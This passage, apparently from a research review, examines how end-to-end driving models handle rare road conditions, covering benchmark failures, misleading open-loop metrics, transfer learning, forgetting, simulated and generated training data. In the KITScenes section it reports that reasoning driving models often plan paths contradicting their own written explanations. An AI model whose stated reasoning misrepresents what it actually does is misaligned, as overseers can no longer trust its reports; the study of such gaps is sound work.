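The construction sites allow a cleaner comparison because both routes contain one. When the team removed the main warning sign, TransFuser++'s combined score fell from 33 to 0. PlanT 2.0 relied on the cones instead, and removing them cut its score from 100 to 0, although the large sign was still there. A score of 0 means that no run succeeded, though the car may still have moved. These figures come from very few routes, since 17 kinds of change share 100 pairs, but drops this large are unlikely to be chance. The models had apparently learned that a particular sign or row of cones means a lane change, rather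 than that a car cannot drive through an object.

The models handled the longitudinal changes more easily. They often slowed for deer and zebras, whose long legs resemble a person's, but more often missed pigs and crocodiles. Some of the lost points hardly matter for safety. For example, SimLingo's infractions on altered stop signs rose from 6% to 33% of runs because it stopped too far before the line.

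### Perception against planning

PlanT 2.0 receives the true position of every object from the simulator, so it cannot miss one. Its score still fell more than any other model's, and it fell by 69.5% when the road was fully blocked. It also scored lower on changed routes overall than TransFuser++, which must detect objects from sensor data. Better perception alone would therefore not have fixed these failures. In one blocked-road run, TransFuser++ correctly detected a vehicle in its path and still planned to drive at full speed.

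This is strong evidence that planners can fail without a perception error, but it doesn't show that planning matters more than perception. PlanT 2.0 started with the highest score, so it could lose the most, and it differs from the other models in more than its input. There were also many perception failures. TransFuser++ drew no box around some large obstacles that were plainly visible in its lidar data, and HiP-AD misjudged which way parked cars were facing. SimLingo's score also fell sharply despite its vision-language pre-training. Its written reasoning sometimes described a car or cyclist that did not exist. In *BLUE*, Ling, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that generating this reasoning improved SimLingo's driving on 14.5% of routes in another CARLA test but worsened it on 23.6%.

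Labelling more unusual objects may therefore not be enough. The planner also needs examples in which those objects block the road and the right response is to stop and wait.

### Good scores, bad driving

An open-loop test gives the policy only situations that the human driver reached, so the policy never has to deal with its own mistakes. The test also scores each error separately, although the order of the errors matters. Suppose two policies each choose a heading that is 1° off at 15 m/s, so that their mean squared errors are identical. The first policy's error switches between left and right every tenth of a second, and the car wobbles by less than 3 cm. The second policy's error is always to the right, and the car drifts 26 cm a second and leaves its lane in a few seconds.

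*On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2018) found that models with the same prediction error could drive very differently in the CARLA simulator. The error predicted driving performance better when the test images came from side-angled cameras as well as the forward one, probably because the angled views resemble what a car sees after it has strayed. Prediction error was even more misleading in ChauffeurNet's results, where plain imitation had a lower error than the full model on 10,000 recorded examples but drove much worse.

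Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, compared published results for seven models. UniAD had the smallest distance error but the second-lowest driving score. The reported rank correlation between error and driving score is −0.36, though the seven pairs of values in their table give about −0.14. Either way, distance error barely predicted driving score. They also cite an earlier finding that a small network could match the best open-loop scores on a public dataset from the car's own speed and acceleration, without any view of the road. The test therefore gave a high score to a network with the same problem as in the stop-sign example.

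Newer open-loop scores check whether a planned path would hit something or leave the road. One from the NAVSIM benchmark had a rank correlation of 0.90 with driving score across eight models. This is a clear improvement, but eight models is a small sample, and the other vehicles in NAVSIM replay their recorded movements whatever the policy does. Guan and colleagues recommend that developers support any claim with both a test on real recordings and a closed-loop test in which other road users react.

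However, closed-loop testing alone doesn't expose missing data. PlanT 2.0 had a driving score of 92.4 on Bench2Drive, a closed-loop test with familiar kinds of scenarios, but 73.3 on Fail2Drive's changed routes.

### What the simulator leaves out

The seven models learned to drive in CARLA, which has a small set of objects and standard layouts. A commercial fleet records far more kinds of roadworks, so its policies may depend less on any one sign. Waymo's closed-lane incidents suggest that this variety doesn't remove the problem, but they aren't evidence that the loss would be as large.

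CARLA's traffic and images are also only roughly realistic, and some of its rules are artificial. For example, a fully blocked road clears after 60 seconds, so a car that waits always gets through. A real car might have to turn round or get help.

Gerstenecker and colleagues call success in CARLA necessary but not sufficient for driving on real roads. Calling it necessary seems too strong, because a policy trained on real camera images might fail in CARLA only because the simulated images look artificial, and still stop for a real wall.

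The 16.3% is not an estimate of added danger either, because the team chose how many routes to give each kind of change. A printed picture of a road counts as much as a badly parked car, although drivers meet badly parked cars far more often. To estimate risk from the scores, researchers would need to know how often each situation occurs on real roads and how serious each failure would be.

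## What does pre-training on other data bring to rare driving conditions?

Loose horses are rare in driving data, but the internet has millions of photographs of horses. Transfer learning can make use of these photographs. A network first learns from a large source dataset (pre-training), then adapts to the target task using the available driving data (fine-tuning). Simulated driving can also be source data, but the driving models in this section are pre-trained on photographs, and the newer ones also on text.

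### How a network reuses what it learned

Suppose developers want a network that decides from a camera image how hard to brake. They could proceed as follows:

1. Train a network to name the objects in a large collection of photographs. Its last layer produces one score for each class of object.
2. Remove the last layer and keep the weights of all the others.
3. Add a new last layer with random weights and a single output, the braking in m/s².
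4. Train the result on driving data, usually in small steps so that the old weights change slowly. Some developers freeze part of the old network, which means that training doesn't change it at all.

The early layers of a pre-trained image network respond to edges and textures, and later layers combine these into parts and whole objects. If the driving data contains deer and dogs but no horses, fine-tuning can teach the network to brake when its features for animals activate. A horse probably activates many of the same features, so the car may brake for a horse too.

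But photographs don't show how hard to brake, so the network still needs driving examples that connect animals with braking. PlanT 2.0's failures at blocked roads in Fail2Drive showed that recognising an object is not enough. A model also trained on text might have learned something about the right response, for instance that a frightened horse can bolt. Developers who build on such models hope that this kind of knowledge will also transfer to driving.

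The choice of source data matters a lot, as an early example shows. Hou, Ma and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Steer by Mimicking Features from Heterogeneous Auxiliary Networks*, trained a 50-layer network to predict steering angles from short video clips. They started from the weights of a network for classifying photographs and copied each image filter along the time dimension. Without a good starting point, the network had trouble converging and did worse than a much shallower one.

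Hou and colleagues then added a second source, Cityscapes, a set of street scenes with a label for every pixel. Pre-training on it reduced the average steering error by only 0.1% on one driving dataset and 1.8% on another. Running an existing street-scene network, PSPNet, on the driving images and training the steering network to match its internal features reduced the error by 2.9% and 8.4%. They suggest that the Cityscapes images differed too much from the driving images, a problem that feature matching avoids because PSPNet processes the driving images themselves. All of these errors are open-loop averages, so they don't show whether either method helped in rare conditions.

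### When source data makes things worse

Ben-David and colleagues (2010), in *A Theory of Learning from Different Domains*, worked out how badly a model from one domain can do in another. Let h be a classifier, S the source distribution and T the target distribution. Its error rate on the target satisfies

$$\epsilon_T(h) \le \epsilon_S(h) + d(S,T) + \lambda$$

Here ε_S(h) is h's error rate on the source. The distance d(S,T) is the largest gap, over all pairs of classifiers of the same type, between how often the pair disagrees on the source and how often it disagrees on the target. The last term, λ, is the smallest sum of source and target error that a single classifier of this type can achieve.

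The proof compares h with the best shared classifier, h\*. h can be wrong on the target only where h\* is wrong or the two disagree. Their disagreement rate is at most d higher on the target than on the source, and they can disagree on the source only where at least one of them is wrong. Adding d and these error rates gives the bound.

For rare conditions, d is usually the difficult term. Two networks that decide whether a car should brake, one of which treats dark upright shapes as shadows, might disagree on one in 1,000 daytime photographs but on nine in ten images of pedestrians crossing a motorway at night. The difference makes d at least 0.899. With a source error of 2%, the bound then allows a target error of more than 90%. The network may still do well on the night images, but its good results on the source are no reason to expect that.

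If T is instead ordinary driving, which includes very few such pedestrians, d can be small and the bound low. But the bound then limits only the average error over ordinary driving, which mistakes on such pedestrians hardly affect.

The last term, λ, is large when the source and the target require different answers to the same input. Suppose a network has to choose which side of the road to drive on, with British source data and American target data. If nothing in the images reveals the country, any choice that is right in one is wrong in the other, so λ is close to 1. A model can then do worse on the target than if it had never learned from the source, which is called negative transfer.

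The bound applies to a model used on target data without fine-tuning. Fine-tuning can correct a harmful behavior learned from the source data if the target data contains enough counterexamples. American recordings would soon teach the British network to keep right in normal traffic, but they would contain far fewer examples of swerving around a fallen scooter, so the network could still swerve as it learned to in Britain. Negative transfer is probably hardest to remove in the rare conditions for which developers wanted the extra data.

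*Qwen-Drive-1.0* (2026), from the Qwen team and Huazhong University of Science and Technology, reports a case of negative transfer. The model has a component that predicts which small cubes of space around the car are occupied, and by what. This component scored 20.2 out of 100 on the nuScenes dataset when trained on nuScenes alone, but only 14.8 when trained on both nuScenes and a second dataset, OpenScene.

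The Qwen team blames differences between the two datasets' labels. People labeled nuScenes, while an automatic process produced OpenScene's labels from laser scans and left errors such as occupied cubes floating above the road. No single prediction can match both kinds of label. OpenScene also had over 20 times as many frames, so nuScenes may have had little weight in the average loss. But the object detection score fell only from 35.6 to 33.5, which suggests that the labels were the main problem.

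### Forgetting geese

Fine-tuning can also erase useful knowledge, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. A pre-trained network may recognise geese, but fine-tuning minimises the average loss on driving frames, and almost none of those contain geese. The loss therefore barely rises if the network stops recognising them. The network also uses many of the same weights for other things, so they change as it learns about lanes and traffic lights. Knowledge of rare things is most likely to be lost, because common things keep appearing in the driving data.

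To measure the effect, Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Blind Spot of Adaptation*, looked for unusual images in 15 driving datasets. They gave each element of a scene, such as a police officer or a ship, a rarity score:

$$r(e) = \log\frac{N+\alpha}{n_e+\alpha}$$

N is the total number of images, n_e is the number that contain the element, and α is a small constant that limits the score of extremely rare elements. The team added up the scores in each image, corrected for the number of objects, and kept 1,000 rare scenes after human review. They then asked models to name the noteworthy objects in each scene. A language model gave 1 point for each object the model clearly perceived and half a point for a vague mention.

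InternVL3-8B, a general vision-language model (a model that takes images and text and answers in text), scored 55.2 out of 100. RecogDrive, a driving model built on it, scored 41.3, about three quarters of the original score. In one example, RecogDrive overlooked kerbs and rocks that the original model had recognised, and planned an unsafe path. RecogDrive was trained on 13 driving datasets. Four models trained on a single dataset kept only 32% to 54% of their original models' scores, but they were built on other, mostly weaker models, so the variety of the data may not explain the whole difference.

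Freezing weights is an obvious defence. A popular version of it is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves each large weight matrix W as it is and learns a small addition:

$$W' = W + BA$$

B is a tall, narrow matrix and A is a short, wide one. If W has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. If B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, together they contain only about 131,000 numbers, or 0.8% as many. Developers can remove B and A at any time and get the original model back.

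While LoRA's added weights are active, they affect the response to every image, including images of geese. Mao and colleagues compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on the same 3-billion-parameter model. LoRA kept 64.6% of the model's ability to name rare objects and full fine-tuning kept 64.3%, which hardly supports their claim that LoRA retains more knowledge. LoRA also reduced the score on traffic questions from 28.7 to 22.3, whereas full fine-tuning raised it to 35.4.

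The team's own method kept 79% and raised the traffic score to 41.0. It also freezes the original model, but it trains several small additions and selects among them based on the scene and the question. An addition for dense traffic therefore has less effect on how the model processes a road that is empty except for geese.

These figures measure what a model mentions, which may differ from what it perceives. Fine-tuning on short answers about traffic could make a model stop listing geese even if its visual features still respond to them. A lower score also doesn't show that a car would hit the geese, because the test doesn't involve driving.

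Keeping weights frozen also has a drawback, because the frozen network can't learn what pre-training didn't teach it. The object detector in *Qwen-Drive-1.0* scored 33.5 on nuScenes with the pre-trained weights frozen and 44.0 when training could change them. General image-and-text training had apparently taught the model too little about where objects are in three dimensions.

The Qwen team therefore trained all the weights in one stage but mixed in general material, which made up 31% of the examples. The average score on ten tests of general visual knowledge and reasoning fell only from 67.4 to 66.4. The team then froze the shared model again and trained a separate planner on top of it.

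### Driving models built on vision-language models

Waymo's *EMMA* (2024) starts from Google's Gemini and treats driving as a series of questions about camera images. It writes all its answers as text, including the coordinates of the planned path. Waymo chose this design to use as much of Gemini's knowledge of the world as possible. It reports state-of-the-art or competitive results for planning, object detection and road layout. These results come from broad benchmarks, so they are not direct evidence about rare conditions.

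NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) builds on Cosmos-Reason, a vision-language model already trained on 3.7 million questions and answers about the physical world. About 24,700 of its training examples were driving videos. NVIDIA then trained the model to predict paths and write down reasons for its decisions, and finally used reinforcement learning to improve its reasoning and make its actions consistent with it. NVIDIA reports up to 12% better planning on challenging cases than a version that only predicts paths, and 35% fewer departures from the road in closed-loop simulation. This comparison tests the value of written reasoning, so it doesn't show how the model would have driven without pre-training.

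*Qwen-Drive-1.0* makes the most explicit case for pre-trained knowledge in rare scenes, arguing that no finite driving dataset can contain every situation. The model scored 7.91 out of 10 on Waymo's long-tail dataset, based on the labellers' ratings, while a small conventional network scored 7.54 on the same measure in the earlier comparison by Xu and colleagues. The difference is modest, and as with Poutine, some of it may come from reinforcement learning that used the measure as a reward. Qwen-Drive-1.0 was trained this way on 479 rated scenes from the dataset.

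*STEER* (2026), by researchers at Fudan University, Li Auto and elsewhere, includes a more direct test of extra pre-training, starting from the general model Qwen2.5-VL. Pre-training on public driving questions raised the fine-tuned model's score on the NAVSIM planning benchmark from 85.9 to 86.5. After reinforcement learning, the model scored 91.2 with or without the extra pre-training. The extra pre-training reduced the computing time for reinforcement learning by 3.5%.

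DiffusionDriveV2, which uses lidar but no language model, also scored 91.2 in the same comparison, so a model can reach a high average on NAVSIM without general knowledge. That knowledge might still matter in rare scenes, which have little effect on the average. Speed is another obstacle. *STEER* takes 5.1 seconds on average to produce a path, though NVIDIA reports 99 milliseconds for *Alpamayo-R1*.

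### KITScenes LongTail

A dataset first released in March 2026 tests such models on uncommon situations. For *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving*, Wagner, Taş and colleagues (2026) collected 1,000 nine-second scenarios over two years, mainly in and around Karlsruhe, Heidelberg, Mannheim and the Black Forest. The scenarios include roadworks, accidents, closed roads, bad weather, night driving and overtaking at more than 100 km/h. Some show ordinary intersections, which test whether a model follows instructions. Each scenario has images from six cameras and an instruction, such as to overtake a particular truck.

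Given what has happened so far, a model plans the next five seconds of driving. Its score depends on which of three reference paths the plan most resembles. A reference path like the expert's is worth 10 points, one with the right manoeuvre at the wrong speed is worth 7, and a reasonable one that ignores the instruction is worth 4. A path that leaves the road is worth 1, and one that crashes is worth 0. The score also falls if the plan matches a good path only partly or is uncomfortable. A plan that matches none of the references gets 3.5, so a plan that crashes can score higher if none of the reference paths includes that crash.

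Many models also generate text describing the intended driving actions. For each scenario, Wagner and colleagues extracted four actions from this text, namely steering and acceleration for the first three seconds and for the last two. They compared these with the planned path and counted a scenario as fully coherent only if all four matched. They also used a simple model of how a car moves to turn the described actions into a path. For four driving models, they removed the reasoning.

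| Model | Fully coherent scenarios | Score | Score when following its stated actions | Score without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | – | 3.29 | – | – |
| DMAD | – | 3.52 | – | – |
| AutoVLA | 29% | 3.13 | 3.90 | 3.30 |
| OneVL | 39% | 3.91 | 4.42 | 3.85 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 16% | 4.69 | 4.30 | 4.81 |
| Alpamayo 2 | 14% | 5.06 | 4.69 | 5.10 |
| Cosmos-Reason2 | 50% | 3.65 | 4.01 | – |
| Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 | 44% | 4.40 | 4.55 | – |
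| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 33% | 4.18 | 4.31 | – |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 39% | 4.05 | 4.10 | – |

UniAD and DMAD are conventional end-to-end models that don't write out their reasoning. Most of the reasoning models score higher than these two, but AutoVLA scores lower than both. Even the best reasoning model, Alpamayo 2, has a median score of 3.5, which is the score for a plan that matches no reference.

The models' planned driving often contradicts the actions they describe in text. A model may write that the lane ahead is closed and that it will slow down and steer left, but then plan to continue straight at the same speed. In a separate test, the software that interprets the text classified reworded actions correctly 95% of the time on average, so the contradictions are probably not an artefact of misread text.

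For eight of the ten reasoning models in the full comparison, following the model's stated actions scored better than following its own path. Wagner and colleagues conclude that these models reason adequately but fail to turn their reasoning into a path. However, part of the improvement may come from the method used to convert words to steering and acceleration. The team tuned this method on expert drives from the same dataset, whereas the models planned without any training on that dataset. The tuning could raise the score by better matching how sharply people brake and steer in these recordings, even if the stated intention were no better than the one behind the model's path.

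The two Alpamayo models are exceptions, since their own paths were better than their stated actions. Removing their reasoning changed the paths little and, if anything, improved them. Raising the randomness of the text until it was nonsense made the paths only moderately worse. The planner can use the images directly, so it probably relies very little on the written reasoning.

### Does general knowledge cover the long tail?

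KITScenes gives good reason to distrust the models' written explanations, but much weaker reason to think that pre-training is useless. The results would count heavily against pre-training if a model applied its general knowledge mainly by reasoning in words. However, that knowledge can also reach the planner through visual features. For example, a network that has learned what a horse looks like can brake for one without first writing the word "horse".

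The best evidence that general knowledge helps comes from the general-purpose models, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna. Both scored higher than the specialised driving models UniAD and DMAD, even though they received only one front-camera image and the driving models received images from all the cameras. However, UniAD is usually trained on nuScenes, where speeds reach only about 60 km/h, so it might plan badly on a German motorway because the speed is unfamiliar rather than because it lacks general knowledge.

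The results for the Alpamayo models are harder to interpret. In the Qwen team's tests of general knowledge and reasoning, Alpamayo 1.5 averaged 14.7, compared with 55.1 for the 8-billion-parameter version of Cosmos-Reason2, the model family Alpamayo 1.5 is built on. Trouble with the required answer format probably accounts for some of this very large drop. Yet Alpamayo 1.5 planned considerably better than Cosmos-Reason2 on KITScenes. A driving model can evidently lose most of its ability to answer general questions and still handle unusual roads better than before. Either specialised driving data matters more than general knowledge, or the useful general knowledge survives in a form that such questions don't test.

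None of these comparisons isolates the effect of general pre-training on driving in rare conditions. Fail2Drive doesn't either, but it found that SimLingo's score fell by 23% on changed routes despite the model's vision-language pre-training. The claim that general knowledge covers the long tail therefore goes well beyond the evidence. A narrower, more plausible claim is that pre-training helps a car recognise unusual objects if fine-tuning doesn't erase that ability.

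Knowing the right response in words would also not be enough. Wagner and colleagues took the expert drivers' paths, reduced them to the same short list of steering and acceleration commands, and turned those commands back into paths. The resulting paths scored only 5.93 out of 10. A command to slow down and steer left doesn't specify how much or exactly when, and a car beside a row of cones has little room for error.

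## Can simulated accidents and generated scenes replace missing data?

A photograph of a horse can help a network recognise one on the road, but it contains no driving data. A simulator can generate the horse, the road and the car's response, and developers can stage any number of collisions without hurting anyone. It is harder to show that a policy trained on simulated scenes drives better in real emergencies.

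### Pre-training on staged crashes

Akhauri, Zheng and Lin (2020), in *Enhanced Transfer Learning for Autonomous Driving with Systematic Accident Simulation*, used simulated crashes as source data for transfer learning. They rejected dashcam videos of real crashes, which are easy to find online, because the images are often too coarse and a single fixed camera misses much of the scene. The videos also often lack labels such as the steering angle, which the network had to learn to predict.

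They started instead from a US government report that describes 37 situations leading to crashes and gives statistics for 17 of them. In the Unity game engine, they built a straight two-lane highway and a four-way intersection to model 15 situations, such as a driver running a red light or drifting out of a lane. They left rear-end collisions out of the training because they used only a forward-facing camera.

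Each run lasted ten seconds and involved two cars, one driven properly and one dangerously. The software drew random values for six parameters before each run: the car's mass, its speed, its braking force, the fog, and how far it moved along and across the road when changing lanes. Most of the values centred on ordinary driving, but the cars still met often because at intersections they started at equal distances from the centre. Of about 1,000 runs, 28.97% ended in contact. The team also kept runs that ended in near misses, for much the same reason that Liu and Feng want them in a training set.

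Akhauri and colleagues then trained a nine-layer network modelled on PilotNet to predict the steering angle from images from the properly driven car. They continued its training on real driving and compared it with an identical network that started from random weights and was trained only on the real driving. On 166 real test images, the average steering error was 3.32° for the network that started from random weights and 2.28° for the pre-trained one, a reduction of 31%. The pre-trained network needed 10 passes through the real data to reach about the same loss as the other reached in 20.

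### Steering is not crash avoidance

Akhauri and colleagues acknowledge that they had no labelled recordings of real crashes to test on. The 2.28° figure therefore measures how closely the network matches a human's steering in ordinary driving. The error could fall this far even if the network responded no differently when another car ran a red light.

The evidence that pre-training helps the car avoid crashes consists of two examples in a different simulator, DeepDrive. In one, the car without pre-training hits a vehicle while changing lanes, but the pre-trained car passes it safely. In the other, the pre-trained car turns right and avoids a vehicle that is wrongly crossing an intersection. Two examples can't establish a crash rate, especially if the researchers picked them as illustrations.

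The comparison also lacks a control. A network could learn to find lane edges from pre-training on any pictures of roads, and that helps with ordinary steering. To isolate the effect of the accidents, the team would have to pre-train a third network on the same number of frames from the same simulated roads, but without the dangerous car. If that network's error were 2.30°, the accidents would account for only 0.02° of the 1.04° improvement. With only 166 test images, the team would also need to train each network several times from different random starting weights to see how much the error varies by chance.

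The labels may be a bigger problem than the missing control. In the simulator, each car follows its own waypoints and doesn't respond to the other. In a run that ends in a crash, the properly driven car therefore apparently keeps to its route until the other car hits it, and its steering becomes the label. A network that imitated those labels perfectly would also keep to its route until it was hit. Since the labels don't show how to escape the danger in the images, it is hard to see how the network could have learned the right turn in the second example from them. A better simulator would use the other car's planned route to calculate an evasive path, and would use that path as the label.

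### From simulated lane changes to real ones

Simulated crashes can also train a network that predicts collisions but doesn't steer the car. In *Spatio-Temporal Scene-Graph Embedding for Autonomous Vehicle Collision Prediction*, Malawade, Yu and colleagues (2021) trained one on lane changes in the CARLA simulator. Their system reduces each camera image to a scene graph, which records objects and the relations between them. The graph might show that a car is in the left lane, ahead of the camera car and within 16 feet of it. A neural network then uses the sequence of graphs to predict whether a collision will follow.

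The graph leaves out the colours and textures that make simulated images look artificial, which should make transfer easier. To test this, Malawade and colleagues trained their network on simulated clips and applied it, without adaptation, to 571 real lane changes that Honda recorded. They scored it with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for random ones. Plain accuracy would be misleading because a network that never predicted a collision would be correct about 88% of the time.

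The scene-graph network's average score fell from 0.53 on simulated clips to 0.33 on real ones, while the score of a network that works directly on images fell from 0.25 to 0.06. Malawade and colleagues conclude that scene graphs transfer better, and their network did keep a larger proportion of its score. But both networks lost about 0.2, so the scene-graph network's lead barely changed.

The real clips came from mostly safe driving. Human annotators marked about 70 of them as collisions or near collisions, and probably few of those involved contact. Malawade and colleagues also had dashcam clips of real crashes, but did not test transfer from simulation on them. They expected poor results because the simulated training data contained only highway lane changes, while the crash clips contained a wide range of manoeuvres. A network trained directly on the crash clips scored 0.40.

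### An opponent that looks for weaknesses

Akhauri and colleagues chose their parameters before training, so the simulated dangers did not change as the network improved. In adversarial training, a second model controls another road user and searches for behaviour that the current driving policy handles badly. As the policy improves at handling that behaviour, the second model searches for other behaviour that it still handles badly.

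*Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) presents a method of this kind, ADV-0, which starts from traffic recorded by Waymo. For a starting scene X, a model trained on ordinary traffic gives each possible path Y of another vehicle a probability P_prior. The ideal adversary would change these probabilities to

$$P_{\text{adv}}(Y\mid X)=\frac{1}{Z}\,P_{\text{prior}}(Y\mid X)\,e^{-J(Y)/\tau}$$

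J is the total reward that the driving policy earns when the other vehicle follows path Y. The policy loses reward for crashing, leaving the road or making little progress. The temperature τ determines how strongly the adversary favours harmful paths, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1.

As an invented example, suppose the other vehicle stays in its lane with probability 0.999, in which case the policy's reward is 1, or cuts in sharply with probability 0.001, in which case the reward is 0.3. With τ at 0.1, the adversary cuts in about 52% of the time, compared with once in a thousand scenes in ordinary traffic. But if the traffic model gives a path zero probability, the adversary never chooses it, however dangerous it would be.

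Nobody can calculate this distribution exactly, so ADV-0 approximates it. The adversary proposes paths, and the software estimates the policy's reward against each one by comparing it with the policy's recent paths through the same scene. The adversary then learns to prefer the path in each pair that lowers the policy's reward more, with a penalty for moving too far from ordinary traffic. The policy trains against the updated adversary, and the process repeats.

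Policies trained this way crashed in 15.9% of simulations in which the other vehicles repeated their recorded movements, compared with 20.9% for policies trained only on such replays. Averaged over these replays and four kinds of adversarial traffic, the crash rates were 24.0% and 32.0%. Three of the four kinds of adversarial traffic came from methods other than ADV-0, so the policies had learned more than how to handle the traffic ADV-0 generates. They still crashed often, but some of the crashes may have happened because replayed vehicles can't brake or swerve for a car that wasn't in the original recording.

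Another test used recorded scenes that the policies had not trained on, selected for extreme danger or unusual movements. When other vehicles could react, policies trained against ADV-0 had near misses in about 63% of the scenes, compared with 90% for policies trained on replays. This measure excludes collisions, so it could also fall if near misses became crashes, but that seems unlikely here because the average minimum time to collision rose from 0.59 to 0.99 seconds. Policies trained against a simple rule-based adversary did just as well as those trained against ADV-0 on another measure of safety margin, the time between one road user leaving a spot and another reaching it.

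This is better evidence than the steering error that Akhauri and colleagues reported, because the scenes are dangerous and the policies have to drive through them. But the policies did not drive from camera images, so the test doesn't show whether a car would recognise the danger.

*Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* also derives a lower limit for performance on real roads:

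$$J_{\text{real}} \ge J_{\text{adv}} - \frac{\gamma V_{\max}\sqrt{2}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{D}$$

D measures how far the adversary has moved from the ordinary traffic model, V_max is the highest value the policy can achieve, and γ is the factor by which training discounts future rewards. With γ at 0.99, a common choice, and D at only 0.01, the amount subtracted is 14 times V_max, which puts the limit so far below zero that it rules out almost nothing. The amount subtracted falls below V_max only when D is less than about 0.00005, and an adversary that close to ordinary traffic would hardly be adversarial. The derivation also assumes that real traffic stays close to the traffic model, which is least certain for rare events.

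### Real events with generated side views

The dashcam videos that Akhauri and colleagues rejected may be usable. *OpenLongTail* (Liu, Chen et al., 2026) takes a video from one forward-facing camera and generates the views that a self-driving car's other cameras would have recorded. It estimates how the car moved and how far away each part of the image is, then calculates where objects in the front view would appear in the other cameras. For the rear cameras it uses earlier frames, since the car has already driven past what is now behind it. A video generator fills in what the front camera never recorded.

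The team tested the generated views by fine-tuning NVIDIA's driving model Alpamayo-R1, which takes four camera views. Only the left and right views were generated. The front view was real, and the telephoto view was cropped from it. The fine-tuned models then drove through long-tail scenes in AlpaSim, a simulator that reconstructs recorded places in 3D and renders new camera images as the car moves. The table shows AlpaSim's own driving score, where higher is better.

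| Data used for fine-tuning | Driving score | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.534 | 58.8% |
| 10,000 random clips | 0.716 | 11.1% |
| Random clips + NVIDIA long-tail clips, real side views | 0.764 | 0% |
| Random clips + NVIDIA long-tail clips, generated side views | 0.748 | 0% |
| Random clips + NVIDIA and Waymo long-tail clips, real side views | 0.736 | 5.6% |
| Random clips + NVIDIA and Waymo long-tail clips, generated side views | 0.748 | 5.6% |

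Most of the improvement that Liu and colleagues emphasise, a rise from 0.534 to 0.748 and an absence of collisions, came from the random clips. These clips alone cut the collision rate from 58.8% to 11.1%. They may have adapted the model to the cameras and roads in the test, or given it more practice at driving. Either way, a model can improve greatly in rare scenes without training on data selected for rarity.

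The remaining drop, from 11.1% to zero, may be a difference of only two collisions. Liu and colleagues describe 106 runs, two for each of 53 events, but no whole number of collisions in 106 runs gives 11.1% or 5.6%. Two collisions and one collision in 18 runs do give those figures, and the other percentages also fit 17 or 18 runs. If each model had 18 runs, zero collisions would be compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 15%. If the long-tail clips made no difference, both collisions would still occur with the model without those clips about a quarter of the time.

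The long-tail clips were also added to the 10,000 random ones, and no model received an equal number of extra random clips instead. As in Akhauri and colleagues' experiment, the comparison therefore doesn't separate the effect of rare events from the effect of more training.

The comparison between real and generated side views is more convincing because only the side views differ. The scores of 0.764 and 0.748 are close, so the generated views seem to be a usable substitute, even though a typical pixel in them was wrong by more than a fifth of the full brightness range on unfamiliar scenes. The driving model may need only the general layout, or the side views may hardly matter in these scenes. The team could check the second explanation by fine-tuning a model with blank side images.

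Adding Waymo's long-tail clips with generated side views improved the scores for cyclists, unusual vehicles and work zones, but lowered the score at complex intersections from 0.747 to 0.699. Liu and colleagues suggest that the clips came from the wrong kind of intersection, since they found 62 examples of people directing traffic in the NVIDIA data and none in Waymo's. Xu and colleagues list such scenes among the Waymo dataset's categories, so the clips used here may have been unrepresentative. The explanation is plausible, but the worse collision rate at these intersections probably reflects one crash in eight runs.

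All of these rare events happened in front of a camera. The method makes more recordings usable, which could be valuable because many people own dashcams, but it doesn't create events that nobody recorded. Liu and colleagues show generated views for ordinary dashcam videos, but they didn't use any of these videos to train the fine-tuned models in the table. Crash videos would also bring back the problem with Akhauri and colleagues' labels, because the path the driver took often led to the crash.

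### Generating the event itself

A generative world model produces video of a scene and continues it in response to the car's actions. Waymo (2026) announced the Waymo World Model in February. It is built on Genie 3, Google DeepMind's general model for interactive environments, and generates both camera and lidar data. It can also continue a real recording with generated images. Waymo's examples of exceedingly rare events include a tornado and an elephant.

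According to The Decoder, conventional driving simulators learned only from driving data, whereas Waymo's model draws on Genie 3's broader knowledge of the world. The case for building driving policies on vision-language models is similar, but here the general knowledge goes into the training scenes instead of the policy. A generator that has learned what elephants look like from other videos can put one on a road even if no Waymo car has encountered one.

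The Decoder also mentions flooded streets among the generated scenes. About ten weeks after the announcement, the flood in San Antonio swept away a Waymo car, which shows that being able to generate a hazard doesn't guarantee that the cars can handle it. Generated floods may still be useful, since it isn't publicly known whether Waymo had used them to train or test the software in that car.

A generated flood scene also needs to be paired with the correct driving response. Brown water can look the same whether it is ten centimetres deep or a metre deep, but a car can only drive through the shallower water. A video model can produce a convincing surface without representing any particular depth. Unless engineers specify the depth and calculate its effect on the car, the policy cannot reliably learn from the scene whether to drive through or stop.

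NVIDIA has released much more of its material. Its *Cosmos Drive Dreams* dataset contains 81,802 generated videos based on 5,843 recorded ten-second clips, or about 14 videos per clip. The generator starts from each clip's labels, which include a map, boxes around objects and lidar data, and can render the scene in rain, snow or fog. The videos vary in appearance, but 14 versions of one cut-in still provide only one example of how a driver cuts in.

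NVIDIA reports that the generated data eases long-tail problems, improves lane and object detection, and leads to better performance in fog and rain. Fog and rain suit the method well. Fog is uncommon in many datasets, but developers know what it looks like, and it usually leaves the road layout unchanged. Better performance in fog is weak evidence that the method would help with a traffic break or an officer's hand signals, where the car has to understand what people are doing.

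Developers could test generated events directly by choosing a kind of event they have real recordings of, such as loose animals, and removing all those recordings from the training data. They would generate replacements from written prompts, train a policy on them, and test it on scenes reconstructed from the real recordings. They would compare it with a policy trained on the same number of generated ordinary scenes and with one trained on real recordings of animals. If the generated animals helped almost as much as the real ones, developers would have good reason to trust the method for similar animals that nobody has recorded.

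### Images that only look real

In their survey *Latent World Models for Automated Driving*, Zeng and Dong (2026) warn that more realistic images don't necessarily lead to safer closed-loop driving. People judge a generated street by whether it looks right overall, but a network may depend on details they ignore, such as the sharpness of an edge or the noise pattern of a particular camera.

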